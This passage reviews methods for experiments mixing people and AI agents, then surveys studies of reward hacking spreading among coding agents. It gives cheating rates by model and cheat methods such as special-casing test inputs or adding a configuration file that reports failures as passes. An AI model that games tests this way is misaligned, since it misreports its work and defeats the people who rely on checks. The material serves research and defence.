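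The example also treats the 200 people as independent, but members of the same network are not. To calibrate a network outcome such as average travel time, researchers would need to simulate each real network with the same composition and compare each simulation's result with that of its real network.

### Designing a hybrid experiment

The most direct test is a hybrid experiment, a controlled experiment in which people and AI agents take part in the same groups. It should include the share of agents expected in the target network and several other shares, because a mixed group can do better than both all-human and all-agent groups or, as in the picture-description game, worse than both.

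The same experiment should include an all-human group and an all-agent group, run on the same dates with the same instructions and incentives. The tangram experiment lacked an all-agent group, and the traffic game's human and agent sessions were not closely matched.

Researchers also need to separate what agents do from what people believe about them. They can tell some groups exactly which members are AI and others only that AI agents may be taking part. If the results differ, part of the effect comes from people knowing which members are AI. They should also test different models, since the choice of model strongly affected consensus in the tangram game.

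The number of rounds can also change the result. The networks in the first story experiment would have ranked differently if it had stopped after ten rounds. A pilot can show roughly when the outcome stops changing, and the main experiment should run past that point.

### Counting networks instead of people

Members of a network influence each other, so each additional person in the same network adds less information than a person in a new one. For an average across individuals, the equivalent number of independent people is

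number of people / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same group. With groups of 24 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.3. An experiment with 240 people in ten such groups therefore carries the information of about 73 independent people. Larger groups would help little. At this correlation, even an enormous group is worth no more than ten independent people.

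A study that places 240 people in ten networks has only ten observations of any outcome that belongs to a whole network, such as whether the network adopted a convention. Researchers should therefore assign whole networks to conditions at random and analyse the results by network.

This makes hybrid experiments expensive, though less so at high agent shares, because each network needs fewer people. The table shows the cost of running 20 networks of 24 members at each share:

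| Agent share | People per network | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 480 |
| 25% | 18 | 360 |
| 50% | 12 | 240 |
| 75% | 6 | 120 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1,200 people. With 20 networks in each condition, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two conditions. Detecting smaller differences would take more networks. Testing two models and two labelling rules at every mixed share would raise the total to 3,360 people. A smaller plan is to run the full range of shares once, then repeat only the target share, once with a different model and once with a different labelling rule. If the target share is 25%, each repeat adds 360 people, for a total of 1,920.

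### Running people and agents together

Until recently, researchers who wanted to run live groups of people and agents often had to build their own software. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform that lets them do this without writing code. A researcher assembles an experiment from stages such as chats, surveys, elections and payments. People join through a link and can wait in a lobby, where they read the instructions and answer comprehension questions. The researcher then moves them into groups and can add LLM agents as participants or moderators.

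One person who leaves a live group can spoil the data for everyone else, so the platform shows who is inactive, sends attention checks, and lets the researcher replace someone during a session. The Lost at Sea study, which ran on this platform, enrolled 824 people but kept only 748 because it dropped every group in which someone failed to finish. Larger networks are more likely to lose someone. If each person has a 3% chance of leaving, 89% of groups of four will finish intact but only 48% of groups of 24.

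The agents also had three habits, any of which could have revealed which members were AI in an experiment that was supposed to hide it. Early versions replied to nearly every message, so the developers had agents decide whether to respond before writing anything. Faster models then began to dominate conversations, and the developers added a typing speed, in words per minute, to slow them down. Some agents with names such as "Anonymous Bear" made puns about bears, so the developers now instruct agents by default to ignore what their names mean.

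Making agents seem more human can also remove behavior the researcher needs to study. If agents in the target network will answer instantly and comment on everything, researchers who slow them down in an experiment may underestimate their influence. Adding a delay makes sense for isolating the effect of what agents say, but to forecast what will happen after deployment, researchers should let agents work at their real speed.

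In a year of public use, 88 researcher accounts created 597 experiments on the platform, with 9,195 participant entries. Of the 222 experiments from the last six months, 74% had no participants and were probably trials of the set-up, and 39% included an LLM as a participant or moderator. Neither of the two large studies that Qian and colleagues describe in detail mixed people and agents as peers. The election study had no AI in its live groups, and the bargaining study gave each player a private AI assistant. The platform makes a hybrid experiment much easier to build, but researchers still have to recruit enough people to fill the networks.

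### Using simulations to choose what to test

The most modest use of a sandbox is to suggest hypotheses. Researchers can try hundreds of rules or network designs on agents and test only the most promising ones on people. If a suggestion is wrong, they waste one human experiment but do not draw a false conclusion. Small human pilot studies also produce many false leads, so a simulation does not have to be very accurate to be a useful alternative to them.

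However, a simulation used to choose which effects to test with people must separate real effects from absent ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a replication of 156 studies by Cui and colleagues. Depending on the model, LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Suppose 10 of 100 possible effects are real. At those rates, a simulation would produce significant results for about 8 of the real effects and 75 of the other 90, so choosing from those results would be no better than choosing at random from all 100. These are the highest rates across the models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects, but the example shows why a list of significant simulated results is a weak guide.

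Simulations may do better at identifying large effects. The same paper describes four experiments by Manning and colleagues in which simulated agents predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two failures were among the smaller effects.

### The case for wider use

Others see a larger role for simulation because human experiments are slow and expensive, and some populations are hard to recruit. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs an experiment from a written question, runs it with up to 100,000 agents and drafts a report. Researchers can step in at every stage. In one test, the system simulated public goods games with a leader and concluded that followers responded more to how much the leader contributed than to the leader's intentions. The team then ran the games with 120 people. Average results in the human and simulated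 conditions had a correlation of 0.915.

This is good evidence that a simulation can find a pattern that also appears in people. It is weaker evidence about the size of that pattern, because a correlation ignores constant differences. If agents contributed 20 tokens more than people in every condition, the correlation would still be 1. Researchers have also studied public goods games for decades, so success with them may not extend to a new kind of network.

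*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) shows how unevenly a simulation can match people even within one study. Hoq and Weninger used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. They had three models answer as each participant and analysed all the answers in the same way. The label changed the ratings of people and of every model, but it explained roughly 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in a small Llama model's. People also rated headlines that favoured their own political side as more accurate than headlines that favoured the other. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of that gap, Gemma 36% and Llama none. Hoq and Weninger conclude that researchers must establish agreement between models and people separately for each hypothesis. Their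 simulated participants also answered alone, so even GPT-5.2's close match does not show how it would behave in a group.

The evidence required therefore depends on what researchers want to do with a sandbox finding:

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Choose what to test with people | The finding survives changes of wording and model, and the simulation has picked out real effects before |
| Claim that agents will behave this way at work | Tests with the deployed models and instructions, and with real human input |
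| Claim that an effect has the same direction in a mixed network | A hybrid experiment at the expected agent share, with both pure conditions |
| Claim a particular size | Enough whole networks to estimate it, with real stakes and a margin of error set in advance |
| Claim the same mechanism | An experiment that changes the suspected cause in mixed groups and tracks individual decisions |
| Use simulations in place of further human tests | Accurate forecasts for a random sample of the cases they will cover |

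The last use needs a random sample because researchers otherwise tend to test familiar cases, which the model may have seen in training. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes Manning and Horton's method for avoiding this. Researchers first define every case they care about, such as 200 combinations of agent share, payoff and rule. They then test a random selection with people and see how often the simulation was right. If it gave the correct direction in 27 of 30 cases, they could estimate that it would be right in about 90% of the 200, with a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 98%. The estimate would hold even if the model had memorised some cases, because those would be as common in the sample as in the full set. The estimate would not cover a new rule outside the 200, and each of the 30 tests would need enough mixed networks to establish the direction among people.

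## An untested case: cheating that spreads among coding agents

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the work. A coding agent might write a program that returns the answer a test checks for without computing it. Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so one agent's cheat can spread to the others. Several experiments in 2026 found that such cheats spread, but none included people in the teams.

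### One faulty test

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents programming tasks that no agent can complete honestly, because at least one test contradicts the instructions. For example, a program meant to identify prime numbers might face a test that it passes only by reporting that 7 is not prime. A correct program fails that test, so an agent that passes must have cheated, perhaps by adding a line that gives the wrong answer only for 7.

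Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used tasks of this kind in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software usually labelled code "accepted" or "rejected" based on whether it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

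| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

These agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The 94% and 4% come from live teams, where a cheat appeared in the record only if an earlier teammate had cheated, so some of that gap may reflect problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid later ran a fairer test by planting the records. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time without a cheat in the record and 96% of the time with a single accepted cheat in it. With the same planted cheat, GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's went up from 17% to 58%.

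GPT-5.6 Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view is high because the instructions included a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the 68 agents who worked alone and received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and did not receive it. Much of the first cheating therefore came from the instructions, before any agent had a teammate to copy.

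Agents seem to learn from a cheat in the record both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Permission matters, because agents copied the same cheat less often when its label changed from accepted to rejected. But most agents still copied cheats that the software had rejected, probably because they could see from the code how to pass.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the software accepted a cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

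### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents stayed honest, and no work was labelled accepted. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings.

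Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap is weaker evidence of influence than the planted records are, because Vaid did not choose which neighbours cheated, apart from the planted cheater.

The cheating also stopped when the problem changed, and all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the second problem. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

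The choice of model also limits the finding. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Other experiments rank the models differently

Claude models can pick up cheating from other agents' code. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated, then showed other agents examples of the cheating models' code from different tasks. One cheat added a configuration file that made the testing software report failures as passes. After ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used a cheat in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

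The two studies tested no model in common and used different cheats. The form of the cheat clearly matters, since Claude Opus 4.7's cheating rate fell to 19% when the examples instead ended the test program early with a signal of success. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looked like part of an ordinary test setup. Giving agents another try matters too. Once GPT-5.5 could see the errors and revise its code, it cheated in about a quarter of the tasks it had first failed.

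Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller effect across 420 teams and seven models. Each agent had a different task, so it could not copy a teammate's solution. The cheating rate was 66% when a scripted teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone does, 56% when the teammate said that it had reported the faulty test, and 63% when the teammate stayed silent.

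Four of the models had almost no room to change. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did. The other three had average cheating rates of 88% after the admission of cheating, 64% after the honest message and 80% after silence. These rates are high even without a bad example, probably because the instructions were looser than Vaid's. The instructions said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, mentioned three failed attempts, and forbade only changes to the test file.

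### What people might change

The table lists predictions for a team that includes people. "Supported" means experiments have tested the behaviour itself, though not in a mixed coding team. "Plausible" means related evidence favours the prediction, and "unknown" means the evidence is missing or too indirect.

| Role | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Agents will copy some rejected cheats that stay on view | Supported |
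| Reviewer | People will catch most cheats | Unknown |
| Teammate | People will copy cheats, but less readily than the most susceptible agents | Plausible |
| Teammate | A person's early warning will reduce copying by agents | Plausible |
| Teammate | People will usually give such a warning | Unknown |
| Owner | Clear instructions about faulty tests will reduce cheating | Supported |
| Owner | Owners who set only a goal will get more cheating | Plausible |

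### People as reviewers

Hu and colleagues give a formula that helps to show what a reviewer could achieve. Suppose each agent sees *k* passing programs from the previous round, and a small share *x* of them are cheats. The share in the next round is then roughly R·x, where

R = k·θ / u

Here θ is the chance that an agent submits a working cheat after seeing exactly one, and u is the chance that it passes the tests after seeing none. Cheating grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25, so cheating grows.

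If a reviewer lets through 20% of cheating programs and 90% of honest ones, R falls to 1.25 × 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.28. Cheating would then die out unless agents start cheating on their own, as some of Vaid's did.

This calculation assumes that rejected code disappears from view, but in Vaid's reviewer experiment it stayed in the record. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the rejected cheats also cheated. An equally accurate human reviewer could have the same problem.

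People might also be less accurate. Hu and colleagues found that AI reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest work, and most of them approved more cheats when they saw that the code had passed the tests. Human reviewers often see test results too. Program size may also matter. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats in short programs but only 42% to 65% in larger projects.

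The prospect of human review may do little by itself. Ozer and colleagues told half their teams that a human auditor would read the team chat. The instructions forbade agents to discuss their tasks, but agents in those teams did so more often than agents in the other teams (6.3% against 3.2%). They were about as likely to report a cheating teammate (31% against 29%). Some messages addressed the team lead, so agents may have used the chat to reach a person.

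### People as teammates

People also break rules more often after seeing someone else do so, but the effect can be small. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025), 7,033 people chose between two paths. The rule was to take the path that paid $0.50, although the other paid $1. Among people who had watched seven others follow the rule, 39.8% broke it, compared with 45.5% of those who had watched six follow it and one break it.

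That rise of about 6 percentage points is far below the 52 points that one accepted cheat added for GPT-5.6 Luna. Differences between the tasks could explain much of the gap. People already knew how to take the other path, whereas an agent that sees a cheat in the record can also learn the method from it. Also, nobody had approved the violation, while the cheat had been accepted. A programmer who has failed several times and then sees an accepted shortcut might copy it much more readily.

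The person's expectations may also matter. In *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, Rauhut (2013) ran dice experiments and told some people how many others had lied. Those who had underestimated lying then lied more than twice as much as people who weren't told, while those who had overestimated it lied less than half as much. A programmer who assumes that AI agents cheat constantly might therefore react little to one more example.

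Bicchieri and colleagues found no clear difference in influence between violations by members of a person's own group and violations by outsiders. Cheating by an agent might therefore influence people about as much as cheating by a colleague, but the participants in that experiment were all human and were grouped only by how they saw the colours of a dress.

Agents may be less likely to copy a cheat from a person than from another agent. Vaid found that agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters, though this difference may not hold for code written by programmers.

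A person could also post the kind of warning that worked between agents, but may not bother. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2025) let people bid for limited places in a version of a task where cheating was possible and would harm a charity. At most 2.2% bid to keep dishonest people out. A chat message costs less than a bid, so more people might send a warning.

Someone who refuses to cheat may help too. Gross and De Dreu (2020), in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, paired 118 people in a dice game that paid them when they reported the same number. Pairs with at least one strong rule-follower cheated together less. But cheating in that game took two people, while a coding agent can cheat alone.

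### People as owners

Owners' instructions can greatly change how often agents cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of tasks under loose instructions, and on 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On a harder set, letting agents flag a task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Newer models may respond differently, and these agents worked alone.

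Owners may not choose the careful wording. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. The share fell to about 75% when they gave a machine an explicit rule for each roll, 50% when they chose example data to train it, and 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit. People seem more willing to cheat through a machine when they don't have to spell out the cheating.

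"Get the tests to pass" is a similar goal. Whether it leads to cheating probably depends on who suffers from bad code. A contractor paid for passing tests gains from cheating, but a company that has to run the program does not. The same applies to a human teammate who hands part of the work to an agent.

Delegation also removes a person who might refuse to cheat. When Köbis and colleagues relayed requests to cheat fully, people acting as agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time and LLM agents about 60% to 95%, although the models were older, such as GPT-4. Owners who keep control may intervene, as people did when they overrode pricing advice, but they can restore a cheat as easily as remove one.

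### An experiment that could settle it

A testable version of the claim is that an accepted cheat in the shared record raises cheating in coding teams of three agents and one person. Researchers could run teams of four in every mix from all people to all agents, using a model that copies cheats in the sandbox. Half the teams would start with an accepted cheat in the record and half with a correct program that the software had rejected. The people would be programmers paid for accepted work, with the same rule and tools as the agents.

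With 25 teams in each of the ten conditions, the experiment would need 500 people. Two more conditions would add a human reviewer to teams with three agents, bringing the total to 600. Rejected code would stay in the record in one of these two conditions and be removed from it in the other.

The outcome would be the share of each team's submissions in which readers who don't know the team's condition confirm cheating. Each team would count as one observation. If that share has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points between teams, 25 teams per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 points. That is enough to detect an effect like the one among Vaid's agents, but not a 6-point effect like the one Bicchieri and colleagues found in people.

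Researchers should also report cheating separately for people and agents. If a team has three agents that each cheat 94% of the time and one person who never does, its overall rate is about 71%, even though the person has not made the agents more honest.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The accepted cheat clearly raises cheating in mixed teams | The direction transfers |
| The rise matches the all-agent rise within a margin set in advance | The size transfers, though showing this would need more teams |
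| Agents copy as before, but people rarely do | The agents' habit transfers, but the team cheats less |
| All-agent teams show a large rise, but the whole 95% interval for mixed teams is below 20 points | Strong evidence against transfer in size |
| All-agent teams show no rise | The original finding failed to replicate, so transfer remains untested |

### What developers can do now

A developer can first repeat the agent-only test with their own models and instructions, planting an accepted cheat in the shared record. The test is cheap to run, as Ozer and colleagues paid about $51 in model fees for their 420 teams. The developer should vary the type of cheat and let agents revise failed work, since both changed the results in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

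The checks also need testing. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that AI models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 benchmark tasks, or 16%. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Hiding every test nearly eliminated successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench* but made agents worse at ordinary tasks, so a sensible compromise is to show agents some tests and use hidden ones to decide whether to accept their code.

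Developers should tell agents that correct code matters more than passing a faulty test, and give them a way to report faulty tests. Human reviewers could read the code before they see whether it passed. Developers can also remove rejected cheats from the shared record and keep copies where other agents cannot read them. Nobody has shown that this stops the spread of cheating, but it takes little effort and removes the example that agents would otherwise copy.
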